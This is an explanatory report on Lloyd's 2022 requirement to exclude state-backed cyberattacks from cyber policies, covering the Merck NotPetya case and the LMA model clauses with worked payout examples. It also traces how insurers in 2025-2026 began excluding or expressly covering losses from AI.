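# Lloyd's exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks and the insurance of catastrophic AI risk

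## Why Lloyd's ordered exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks in 2022

Lloyd's of London is an insurance marketplace where companies can buy cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking, malicious software and computer system failures. In August 2022 its central body told the insurers trading there to add an exclusion to their standalone cyber policies, which are written specifically for cyber losses. The exclusion had to remove cover for losses from state-backed cyberattacks severe enough to impair a country, and it applied to policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023.

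Insurers faced a similar choice in 2025 and 2026, when they began excluding losses from artificial intelligence. Several proposals would also require AI developers to carry liability insurance for very large harms. The effects of both the exclusions and the proposals depend heavily on whether insurers exclude only the largest losses, roughly as Lloyd's did, or a whole technology.

### How Lloyd's works

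Lloyd's is a statutory corporation, formed by an Act of Parliament in 1871. According to the legal reference text at i-law, it provides and regulates a marketplace in which its members, rather than Lloyd's itself, insure risks on their own account. The members supply capital and form groups called syndicates. Lloyd's *Understanding our marketplace* explains that each syndicate sets its own appetite for risk, while a company called a managing agent runs the syndicate and employs the underwriters who decide what to insure and at what price.

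The central body, usually known as the Corporation, reviews every syndicate's yearly business plan, and the managing agent must keep to the plan the Corporation has agreed. According to Lloyd's *Corporation governance*, the Corporation also has a legal duty to prevent underwriting that threatens the Central Fund. The fund, which Lloyd's *Capital structure* put at about £3.2 billion at the end of 2025, is a common reserve that the governing Council can use to pay valid claims when a member has run out of money. A syndicate that takes on too much risk can therefore cost its competitors money, and the worst case for the whole market is an event that ruins several syndicates at once.

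The Lloyd's Market Association is separate from the Corporation and represents the managing agents. According to its *Who We Are*, it lobbies for them and drafts model policy wordings. Its members may amend or ignore those wordings. When the Corporation set the requirements in 2022, the Association had already drafted clauses that met them.

Both are backed by reinsurance, which the British tax authority's guidance page *LAM10020* describes as insurance for insurers. An insurer pays a reinsurer a premium to take over part of its risk, and the reinsurer may pass some of that risk on in turn.

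### Accumulation

Insurers can bear large losses as long as the losses do not all come at once, which is hard to ensure in cyber insurance. Pain (2023), writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, notes that a single cyber incident can harm many organisations in different parts of the world at the same time, so insurers get less protection from their usual remedy of spreading customers over many places. When a single cause produces losses on many policies at once, insurers call it accumulation, or aggregation.

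A hypothetical insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a limit (the most the insurer will pay) of $10 million and a 1% chance per year of a full claim. The expected number of claims per year is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so the expected yearly loss is $100 million.

If the claims are independent, like fires in distant towns, their number stays close to ten. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 claims, and in 199 years out of 200 the insurer pays no more than 19 claims, or $190 million. Premiums somewhat above $100 million and a moderate reserve will keep it solvent.

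Now suppose that all 1,000 customers run the same software, and that only an attack on that software can produce a claim. The attack has the same 1% yearly chance, so the expected yearly loss is still $100 million (0.01 × $10 billion). But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the remaining one. If it collected $130 million a year and saved all of it, it would need about 77 years to build up $10 billion, and the attack could happen long before then.

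The problem is immediate because Lloyd's requires managing agents to assess the capital that each syndicate needs at a 99.5% confidence level, roughly enough for all but one outcome in 200. By that standard, the first insurer needs $190 million to meet its claims and the second needs the full $10 billion, although their expected losses are the same. Reinsurance helps only partly, because it divides the $10 billion among more companies without reducing the total. If the same attack has also hit other insurers' customers, the same reinsurers will receive those claims too.

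Lloyd's had worried about this for years. In a 2014 market bulletin, *Cyber Risks & Exposures*, it warned of "a dangerous aggregation of exposure" and doubted that managing agents were pricing cyber risk properly.

### NotPetya and the Merck case

On 27 June 2017, a cyberattack turned the worry into actual losses. Intruders had broken into the Ukrainian company that made M.E. Doc, an accounting program that firms doing business in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. They hid malicious software, later named NotPetya, in the program's ordinary updates. It scrambled the data on each machine it reached and displayed a ransom demand. *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, an analysis by the insurer-side law firm Kennedys, notes that no decryption key existed, so paying the ransom did not recover the data.

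The software spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) estimates total losses at $10 billion, and Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* puts insured losses above $3 billion. Verisk counted $50–60 million in insured losses from WannaCry, another worldwide attack that year. The trade news site Artemis reported that most of the insured NotPetya loss fell on property policies, specifically on their business interruption coverage.

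Merck, an American pharmaceutical company, was among the hardest hit. The malware infected about 10,000 of its machines within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover every cause of damage they do not exclude. None was a cyber policy. Together they offered $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. The insurers Merck sued included eleven Lloyd's syndicates.

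Merck's insurers relied on an old exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultants had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya, and S&P Global reported that seven countries had blamed Russia. Merck disputed the attribution to Russia. The courts never settled whether Russia was responsible, because they decided that the exclusion did not apply either way.

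The trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. He wrote that no court had ever applied a war exclusion to similar facts, and that insurers had left the wording almost unchanged for years even though they knew that states carried out cyberattacks. He concluded that Merck could therefore reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare.

Joshua Mooney and Judy Selby, partners at Kennedys, called the decision wrong in an article by the firm that S&P Global attributed to them. They argued that the judge had read the word "traditional" into a clause that did not contain it and had ignored the word "hostile". They also criticized his reliance on precedents about the Korean War, a hijacked airliner and a collision of ships in the First World War, nearly all of which predated the internet. Their best point concerned the exclusion's unchanged wording, which did not list bombs,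 aircraft or rockets either, though nobody supposes that attacks with those fall outside it.

This is a good reply to the trial judge but a weaker one to the ruling on appeal. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court upheld the result for stronger reasons. Under New Jersey law the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit but argued that "hostile" covered any act of ill will by a government. The judges answered that the clause required military action, whatever the weapon. They contrasted cases where courts had applied war exclusions, such as one about a flare that drifted from a military operation onto a milk plant near Saigon, with cases that had no link to fighting. NotPetya had struck a civilian supplier of accounting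 software and its civilian customers.

The court's reasoning is weakest where it describes the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". The White House had called NotPetya part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine, and in 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over it and other attacks. The court also declined to say which cyberattacks, if any, the exclusion might apply to.

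The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but never ruled on it, because the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). Only about $700 million was still in dispute, since many of the original insurers had already resolved their claims. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reported that the terms are confidential. The appeals court's ruling stands.

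### The 2020 rule on silent cyber cover

Insurers had a name for what NotPetya exposed. Silent cover is cover that exists only because a policy neither names a risk nor excludes it; affirmative cover is cover that the policy grants in express words. The trade press files Merck's claim under "silent cyber", though the label fits loosely. Merck's policies expressly treated the corruption of computer data as physical damage. They were silent on whether a state's cyberattack counted as war. (Insurers now use "silent AI" for the equivalent gap in policies that do not mention artificial intelligence.)

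Lloyd's moved against silent cyber cover while the Merck case was still in its early stages. In bulletin Y5258, Lloyd's (2019) required every policy either to grant or to exclude cyber cover. The rule applied first to policies starting on or after 1 January 2020 that insured against damage to the customer's own property, and in later phases to liability insurance and reinsurance. It applied to accidents as well as attacks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, had asked them in January 2019 for plans to reduce unintended cyber exposure, and Lloyd's adopted the regulator's definition of cyber risk. If local law forbade a change of wording, managing agents had to count the policy as covering cyber losses when adding up their exposure.

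The last phase ended in July 2021. *Cyber Underwriting* (2022), a Lloyd's presentation to an insurance committee that advises the US Treasury, reported that 97.2% of policies in the Lloyd's market had a clause settling the matter.

The rule clarified whether policies covered cyber losses, but it did not reduce accumulation, the risk that one attack would trigger claims on many policies at once. An insurer could comply by explicitly granting cyber cover to every customer. If anything, the rule gave businesses whose property insurers now excluded cyber losses a new reason to buy standalone cyber policies, which shifted the risk of a second NotPetya towards the syndicates that sold them.

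### Market Bulletin Y5381

Lloyd's addressed those policies in Market Bulletin Y5381, published on 16 August 2022. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks* (2022) reported on the bulletin that week.

Lloyd's gave accumulation as its main reason. It wrote that losses from cyberattacks could "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb", and that a state could launch such an attack outside a physical war, so an ordinary war exclusion might not apply. Lloyd's already required a war exclusion in nearly every policy outside its specialist war market, but the most common version dated from 1938 and more than 40 versions were in use. Many managing agents had added newer clauses of their own, and Lloyd's wanted all agents to meet the same standard, with legal review.

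Some lawyers for policyholders saw a simpler motive for the new exclusions, which Anderson Kill (2022) described as a response to court decisions such as Merck. The dates only partly support this. The bulletin came eight months after the trial ruling in Merck, but the Lloyd's Market Association had published its four model clauses on 25 November 2021, eleven days before the ruling. The ruling therefore cannot have prompted the drafting of those clauses, though it probably made the old wording look less safe.

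A better objection to the stated reason is that states are not the only source of accumulation. A criminal's self-spreading software or the failure of a large cloud provider could also hit thousands of policies at once, and Lloyd's tests its syndicates against both kinds of disaster. Lloyd's conceded the point in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), its later revision of the rule, but argued that states may intend to disrupt other states, so their attacks may be designed to cause failures across a whole system.

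The bulletin applied to business under two of the codes that Lloyd's uses to classify risks. Code CY is for cyber policies that do not cover physical damage to property, and code CZ is for those that do. Property policies with some cyber cover added on keep their own codes, so a policy like Merck's would have fallen outside the bulletin. For policies under CY and CZ, Lloyd's set five minimum requirements. The exclusion must:

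1. exclude losses from war, declared or not, unless the policy has a separate war exclusion;
2. exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair either a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, subject to the third requirement;
3. make clear whether the exclusion extends to computers outside the impaired state;
4. set out a robust basis on which insurer and customer will attribute an attack to a state;
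5. define its key terms clearly.

The Association's model clauses satisfied all five. A managing agent that wanted to depart from them could ask Lloyd's for permission, giving what the bulletin called a "robust explanation". Lloyd's later wrote that it had granted permission in a limited number of cases, for agreed periods, to allow an orderly move to full compliance. Existing policies could remain unchanged unless they had more than twelve months left on 31 March 2023. Lloyd's also reminded managing agents to check their reinsurance, because a syndicate would have to bear any losses that its own policies covered but its reinsurance excluded.

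The bulletin calls for a clause excluding losses from "any state backed cyber-attack", but its five requirements for that clause cover only attacks that significantly impair a state. If a foreign intelligence service wipes one manufacturer's servers and the country carries on as before, an insurer at Lloyd's may cover the loss. It may also exclude it, since the requirements are a minimum. A common and understandable mistake is to think that Lloyd's banned cover for every state-backed attack. Law firms have helped to spread this mistake. Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for "state backed cyber-attack"* opens with a summary to that effect, and Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* repeats it.

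The second error is to give the threshold as "catastrophic". Insurance Journal used the word in its headline, and Lloyd's used it as a heading in a December 2022 presentation, but it appears in none of the five requirements. "Catastrophic" suggests a measure of total loss, whereas the bulletin's test is how badly an attack impairs a state. An attack that shut down a small country's power grid for a week could meet that test and cost insurers rather little. Software that spread like NotPetya could cost insurers billions across dozens of countries, but the required exclusion would not apply if no single country was significantly impaired.

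## How the model clauses work, and what brokers and buyers objected to

The Lloyd's Market Association drafted four model clauses so that insurers could choose how much cover to keep for state-backed attacks (Davison, 2021, *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses*). The strictest clause excludes every cyberattack by a state, and the mildest keeps cover for many losses outside the country under attack.

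### The four clauses

All four clauses depend on the term "cyber operation", which means a state's use of a computer system, directly or through others, to disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information in a computer system in another state. A criminal gang's ransomware is not a cyber operation unless the gang acts for a state, so none of the clauses excludes it. In the clauses, war means physical force between states, or in a civil war or uprising. The original definition also included the seizure or destruction of property by public authorities. The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies.

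*War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, or LMA 5564, excludes all loss from war and from any cyber operation, however small.

*War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, or LMA 5565, excludes war and three kinds of cyber operation:

1. those that a state carries out in the course of a war;
2. "retaliatory cyber operations" between any of seven specified states, namely China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the UK and the USA;
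3. those with a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning because they disrupt an essential service such as finance, health care or utilities.

For any other cyber operation, the insurer pays up to limits that the parties fill in on the form, one for each operation and one for the whole policy period. If they leave the limits blank, the customer has no cover for cyber operations at all.

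*War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, or LMA 5566, has the same exclusions without the special limits, so the policy covers lesser operations up to its ordinary limit.

*War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, or LMA 5567, uses the term "impacted state" for a country that has suffered a major detrimental impact. It defines a "bystanding cyber asset" as a computer system that is used by the customer or its service providers and located outside any impacted state. The third exclusion does not apply to the effects of an attack on such a system. LMA 5567 also limits the retaliation exclusion to exchanges in which at least two of the seven specified states become impacted states. LMA 5565 and 5566 set no minimum harm for retaliation, so a small American reprisal that damaged one company's server in Russia could leave that company without cover.

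### One attack under all four clauses

Suppose State A, which is at peace with State B, disables B's banks and hospitals for two weeks, and B's government blames A. Neither country is on the list of seven. The malware also reaches a manufacturer, which loses $12 million at its plant in B and $20 million at its plant in C, a country that is otherwise unharmed. The manufacturer's policy has a $50 million limit and no deductible. If the policy contains LMA 5565, the parties have also set a $5 million limit for any single cyber operation.

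B is an impacted state, so an insurer using LMA 5564, 5565 or 5566 pays nothing. Those clauses exclude all loss from the operation wherever it occurs, including the loss in C. Under LMA 5567 the insurer pays the $20 million. The bystander protection depends on where the computers are, not where the factory is, so it would not help if the plant in C had stopped because it depended on a server in B.

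If A has invaded B and the cyberattack is part of the war, the manufacturer recovers nothing under any of the clauses, even for its plant in peaceful C, because the bystander protection applies only to the third exclusion. In The Record's *Lloyd's of London says its controversial cyberwar exclusions could hit profits*, Craig Dunn of the broker Aon said that if a Russian cyberattack on a company's Ukrainian systems spread to its American ones, the American losses would be covered. But LMA 5567 would exclude those losses if the attack was part of the war. NotPetya would have been a hard case, because Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014.

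If the attack happens in peacetime and B's banks and hospitals recover within an hour, the harm is too small to trigger the third exclusion. In that case, LMA 5566 and 5567 leave the full $32 million covered, and LMA 5565 caps the payment at $5 million. But if A and B are on the list of seven states and are retaliating against each other, LMA 5565 and 5566 exclude the whole loss.

Finally, suppose that no government names the attacker. Under the original clauses, the "primary but not exclusive factor" in attributing an attack was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located had attributed it. If computers in two countries were affected, the two governments could disagree. Until a government decided, the insurer could rely on an "objectively reasonable" inference. If the government took unreasonably long or never decided, the insurer had to prove attribution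 with other evidence. An insurer that cannot prove a state was responsible cannot exclude the loss as a cyber operation, and owes the full $32 million under every clause.

| Payment on the $32 million loss (original clauses) | LMA 5564 | LMA 5565 | LMA 5566 | LMA 5567 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm to B, no war | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20m |
| Attack is part of a war | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Minor harm to B, no war | $0 | $5m | $32m | $32m |
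| Minor harm, retaliation between specified states | $0 | $0 | $0 | $32m |
| Insurer cannot prove a state was responsible | $32m | $32m | $32m | $32m |

### Attribution and delayed payment

Insurers were slow to adopt the clauses while they were voluntary. The broker Marsh, which buys cyber policies for its clients, was a prominent critic. Its paper *A cyber continuum*, published in early 2022, called the standard of proof for attribution "too low, too ambiguous, and too skewed in favor of insurers". An insurer could rely on a government statement that was political or badly informed. The law firm Bradley, in *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022), added that the government making the attribution might itself be the attacker. The Russian government's opinion, for example, would have been the primary factor in attributing the NotPetya attack on Russian computers.

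Carey Olsen's *Reforming the 'War Exclusion' in the context of rising Cyber Warfare* (2022) raised a different problem, that governments do not publicly attribute most cyber incidents. The insurer's burden of proof largely answers this, because a customer is better off when nobody can show that a state was responsible. It answers Marsh's objection less well, because once a government has blamed another state, the customer may need evidence about a foreign intelligence operation to rebut the attribution.

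Jean Bayon de La Tour, Marsh's head of cyber for continental Europe, described two alternatives in Commercial Risk's *Marsh rejects LMA cyberwar exclusions*. Insurers could wait for an official statement from the United Nations or NATO, or they could avoid attribution by shortening the period for which they cover business interruption. A shorter period would reduce the largest losses whoever caused them, but customers would also lose cover after ordinary criminal attacks.

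The original clauses also had a harsher term, under which "no loss shall be paid" while a government's attribution was pending. The only time limit was a reference to an "unreasonable length of time". The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until early 2018, more than six months after the attack, and a company with idle factories needs money sooner than that. The Association removed the term in January 2023.

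Removing it did not speed up attribution. Simmons & Simmons expects customers to want a quick decision while insurers want time to investigate. The firm suggests that insurers may pay for the emergency response and reserve the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

### Vague thresholds

Marsh also objected that the clauses did not define "major detrimental impact" and that nobody had explained the choice of the seven states. The Association later dropped the list but kept the phrase. "We still don't have an explanation for that," Brian Warszona of Marsh told S&P Global reporter Dyson (2023). Dyson cites a report by the broker Willis Towers Watson (WTW), which says the Association argued that specific language elsewhere in the clauses makes the meaning clear.

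The clauses give examples of essential services but do not specify how badly a service must fail, or for how long, before the exclusion applies. Two weeks without hospitals would surely be enough and an hour would not, but it is unclear whether two days in one region would be. The law firm Simmons & Simmons asks whether the exclusion would still apply if a state quickly restored its security.

The cyber insurer CFC gave a better reply in *Updated war exclusions bring huge benefits to policyholders* (2023), arguing that older war exclusions had no minimum threshold, so insurers could apply them to attacks with little effect on any country. That is a fair reading of the older wording, but the New Jersey courts had just refused to apply such an exclusion to Merck's NotPetya claim. Because the new clauses name cyber operations, buyers can no longer argue that the exclusion covers only military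 action. For the most severe attacks, buyers are probably worse off than under the old wording as those courts read it.

Some buyers also misunderstood the clauses. WTW found a common belief that all four exclude every cyberattack by a state, but only LMA 5564 does. Others believed that a company providing an essential service had no cover, but under LMA 5566 and 5567 a hospital group or electricity supplier keeps its cover for lesser attacks. If an attack on that one company seriously harms the whole country, the standard wording excludes the company's own loss. Several insurers have since written variants that keep the cover when the attack hits only the insured company.

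### Consultation

Marsh said it had sent comments from 2019 onwards, and that the Association had considered them but published the clauses without fully resolving Marsh's concerns. Glyn Thoms of WTW criticised Lloyd's itself, telling Dyson that it had acted in isolation and that the process would have gone better if clients had been involved. Lloyd's replied that its requirements "followed consultation with the market". Both statements can be true, since Lloyd's could have consulted insurers and brokers without hearing from the companies that would lose cover. Patrick Tiernan, Lloyd's chief of markets, later accepted that there were lessons to learn from how Lloyd's had introduced the rule.

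### The value of cover and lost business

Thoms warned that customers who no longer saw value in cyber insurance would stop buying it, and he considered this a bigger threat to the market than systemic risk.

Tiernan answered that Lloyd's was not abandoning the risk. "We do not class this as exclusions," he told journalists. "We class it as separation." Ordinary cyber policies would cover ordinary attacks, and syndicates that wanted to insure attacks on a national scale would price and write that cover separately, so that Lloyd's could measure it. If a syndicate kept the risk in its ordinary policies, Lloyd's would calculate the syndicate's capital requirement as if it could lose the full limit of each policy. The syndicate could reduce that figure with a sublimit, a lower maximum payout for one kind of loss. Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's wields stick on cyber exclusions* (2023) reported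 that Tiernan also threatened to downgrade syndicates that failed to meet expectations. Syndicates determined to offer the broadest cover in ordinary policies would eventually have to do so outside Lloyd's.

Insuring the excluded attacks separately is a reasonable response to accumulation, because an insurer can then count and cap its exposure far more easily. But it helps customers only if someone sells the separate cover, and Tiernan admitted that new products had been slow to appear. The insurer Beazley hoped to launch one in the summer of 2023, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Beazley hungry for more cyber cover as market pulls past wording glitch*, but in the meantime many buyers had the exclusion and no replacement cover.

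Lloyd's chief executive, John Neal, said in March 2023 that the rule could reduce income in the short term, but that insurers could not give "carte blanche" cover for cyberwar. Beazley's chief executive spoke of a "temporary dampening effect on new business", according to Insurance Insider's *Beazley has seen 'temporary dampening' from Lloyd's war exclusions*. Even so, Lloyd's expected cyber to remain its fastest-growing line of business in 2023, with premiums of up to about £2.8 billion.

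Growth that year fell short of syndicates' plans. In ProgramBusiness' *Lloyd's Execs Urge Underwriting Vigilance as Hard Market Persists*, Tiernan attributed the shortfall in cyber to subdued prices and competition from other markets. The exclusions may have strengthened that competition, because many insurers outside Lloyd's still offered wordings that its rules prohibited. The predicted collapse in demand did not happen, but the exclusions' cost to Lloyd's is uncertain because none of these accounts separates their effect from that of falling prices.

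### The revised clauses of 2022 and 2023

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, supported the original clauses, which its claims manager Helga Munger called "the best I've seen so far" in Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* (2022). Munich Re nevertheless worked with Marsh on a modified version of LMA 5567. Their 2022 clause, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion*, has no retaliation exclusion and does not suspend payment while attribution is pending. It gives weight to a formal or official attribution by the impacted state's government, though the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference if that government has not named anyone.

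The Association made many of the same changes when it replaced its own clauses in January 2023. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023) introduced an A and a B version of each clause. In the A versions, the insurer and customer consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include a government's statement. The B versions have no attribution terms. Because of Lloyd's attribution requirement, a managing agent that wants to use a B version must show that it has agreed another method with customers or explain why it needs none.

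In the worked example, the revision changes the payout only in the case of minor harm during retaliation. The manufacturer would now recover $5 million under LMA 5565A and $32 million under LMA 5566A, instead of nothing.

Some other changes favour insurers. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, the revised LMA 5566A, also excludes cyber operations in "the immediate preparation for a war", such as an attack on communications just before an invasion. The definition of a cyber operation now includes copying information. Marsh had argued that insurers should continue to cover espionage, but *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), the revised LMA 5564A, excludes any theft of data by a state. The other clauses exclude such theft only when it is connected with a war or does major harm to a state.

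The Association also put the bystander protection into the new versions of LMA 5565 and 5566 by mistake, and removed it on 30 January (Davison, 2023, *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updates*). An insurer that used the uncorrected LMA 5566A would have covered the $20 million loss in C without intending to.

### Bulletin Y5433 and the seven types

Insurers and brokers later wrote dozens of their own clauses. Lloyd's sorted these into seven types to track the exposure each clause created, and set rules for every type in Bulletin Y5433 of 14 May 2024.

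| Type | What the clause does | Example | Rule for insurance policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excludes all state-backed cyberattacks | LMA 5564A | Allowed |
| 2 | Excludes attacks in war, and all losses from attacks that significantly impair a state | LMA 5565A, 5566A | Allowed |
| 3 | As Type 2, but covers losses outside the impaired state if there is no war | LMA 5567A | Allowed |
| 4 | As Type 3, but also covers losses from wartime attacks outside the warring states | A Marsh clause | Barred from January 2025 |
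| 5 | Replaces the impairment test with tests of military response and broad infrastructure failure | Clauses from Chubb and Marsh | Allowed |
| 6 | Does not comply, but has temporary permission from Lloyd's | None named | Allowed until permission expires |
| 7 | Does not comply and has no permission, or the policy has no clause | None named | Barred from July 2024 |

Most of the clauses the Lloyd's Market Association has assessed are Type 3. The Marsh clause in Type 4 differs from the one Marsh wrote with Munich Re. If A had invaded B in the worked example, it would have covered the manufacturer's $20 million loss in C, which is the kind of cover Dunn described.

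Lloyd's only explanation was that Type 4 cover "sits outside our standard risk appetite". The likely reason is that losses could accumulate. A war between major powers could bring months of cyberattacks, and under a Type 4 clause every customer outside the warring states could claim for the resulting damage it suffered. Lloyd's still lets syndicates insure those losses, but since January 2025 they have had to do so through a "clear and distinct coverage grant", such as a separate product. Tiernan had called for this separation.

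Type 5 clauses depend on whether a state responded with force and whether infrastructure failed widely, not on how badly a state has suffered. According to Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*, Chubb's clause excludes state-backed attacks that lead to events such as a declaration of war, an order to use force, or military action by NATO. Such events are usually public and much easier to establish than a "major detrimental impact".

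The infrastructure exclusion applies to the rest of the severe losses, those caused by the failure of services outside the customer's control, such as power or telecommunications. An insurer may therefore not have to prove who caused the failure. This removes much of the dispute over attribution, but a customer could lose cover even for an accidental blackout. The exclusion may also exclude less than LMA 5566A does. The manufacturer's losses came from malware on its own computers, so a Type 5 policy might pay the full $32 million if B did not respond with force.

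The rules also extend to reinsurance. *Model State-Backed Cyber War Exclusion Clauses for Cyber Treaty Reinsurance* (Mather and Powell, 2024) includes a clause that lets a reinsurer follow the insurer's own exclusion if that exclusion belongs to Types 1 to 3. WTW had suggested that reinsurers' terms could bring insurers outside Lloyd's closer to the market's rules.

No court appears to have decided a claim under any of these clauses. Simmons & Simmons wrote in March 2026 that cyber wordings, and exclusions in particular, were "largely untested", and that it expected disputes. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber war clauses* confirms that the clauses it lists met Lloyd's requirements when the Association assessed them, but gives no advice on whether any of them will be effective as an exclusion. A court could therefore make a syndicate that had complied fully pay for losses from a major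 attack, even though the syndicate had held no capital against those losses.

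## How insurers are excluding or covering losses from the use of AI

Most business insurance policies do not mention artificial intelligence, so they provide silent cover for many of the losses it causes. AIUC, a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), estimated that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* says most of this exposure is in cyber, general liability, management liability and technology liability policies. AIUC sells policies that explicitly cover AI, so it gains if customers worry about silent cover, but researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI and experts from insurers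 and brokers also worked on the estimate.

Insurers can clarify policies that don't mention AI by explicitly excluding or covering AI losses. In October 2026, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported that some British insurers were choosing explicit cover while American ones focused on exclusions.

### The American standard form, CG 40 47

Commercial general liability insurance pays when someone sues a business over an injury, damaged property or certain other harms, such as defamation. Most American insurers base these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional endorsements (attachments that change what a policy covers) for generative AI.

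The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and that CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from insurance for products and completed work.

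According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". Chatbots and image generators clearly qualify. A camera system that marks factory parts as sound or defective is a harder case, because an insurer could call each mark a "response".

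The phrase "arising out of" matters as much as the definition. Suppose a furniture maker uses a chatbot to draft assembly instructions. An employee edits the draft and a manager approves it, but nobody notices that a warning is missing, and a shelf falls on a customer, who claims $40,000. An ordinary policy would cover the claim, but under CG 40 47 the insurer can argue that the injury arose out of the chatbot's draft. American courts often take those words to require only a loose causal link, which would help the insurer, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly, as the New Jersey judges did in Merck's case. The form has no minimum loss, so the exclusion applies to a $40,000 claim just as it does to a $40 million one.

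### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion that applies to claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley intended it for policies that protect directors and officers against claims about how they run a company, policies that cover mistakes in professional work, and policies for people who manage employee benefit plans.

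*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, includes the full text of an exclusion with the same opening. It applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so the policyholder need not have used AI. The excluded claims include those about a company's failure to detect content that a third party made with AI, a chatbot's alleged promises, inadequate AI training for staff, and the company's own statements about AI. If a fraudster used a faked video call to trick an accounting firm into sending away a client's money, the firm's insurer could refuse to cover the client's claim because the fraudster had used AI.

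CSIS warns that the word "alleged" could let an insurer refuse to pay whenever a plaintiff asserts that AI was involved, however weak the assertion. That is a fair reading of the wording, but plaintiffs usually want the defendant's insurer to pay, so a lawyer who knows about the exclusion will avoid mentioning AI where the case can succeed without it. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls this "classification risk", meaning that cover depends more on how the plaintiff frames the claim than on what the technology did.

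### How many insurers use the exclusions

State regulators review many American policy wordings before insurers can use them. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives a lower figure from presenters at Insuraviews, who counted just over 41% approved and less than 1% refused. Both figures could be right, since more than half of the filings in the second count had apparently been neither approved nor refused.

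An insurer does not have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force by August, but that figure does not show how many customers have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that it may not become clear how widely the exclusions are used until policies come up for renewal.

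A table that CSIS also presents as a picture of insurers' retreat from covering AI is poor evidence of such a retreat. It sets 14 AI-related losses against eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The Geneva Association adapted it from an analysis that the broker Aon published in 2023, before ISO wrote its AI forms. Many of the combinations would be excluded even if AI were not involved. A policy for patent disputes, for example, is not meant to cover physical injuries.

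### Express cover and specialist products

Some insurers have added cover for AI losses rather than excluding them. CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026 and added it to its intellectual property policy in September, following Beazley's launch of AI cover, according to McGee (2026) in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*.

Other companies sell separate AI policies. Armilla AI, backed by the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital, covers legal costs and damages when an AI system makes errors or performs worse than it should, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re has sold its aiSure policy since 2018. The insurer and customer agree on an acceptable error rate for a particular system, and the policy pays if the system exceeds it. If they agreed on 5% and the system reached 8%, the policy would pay even if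 nobody had sued the customer.

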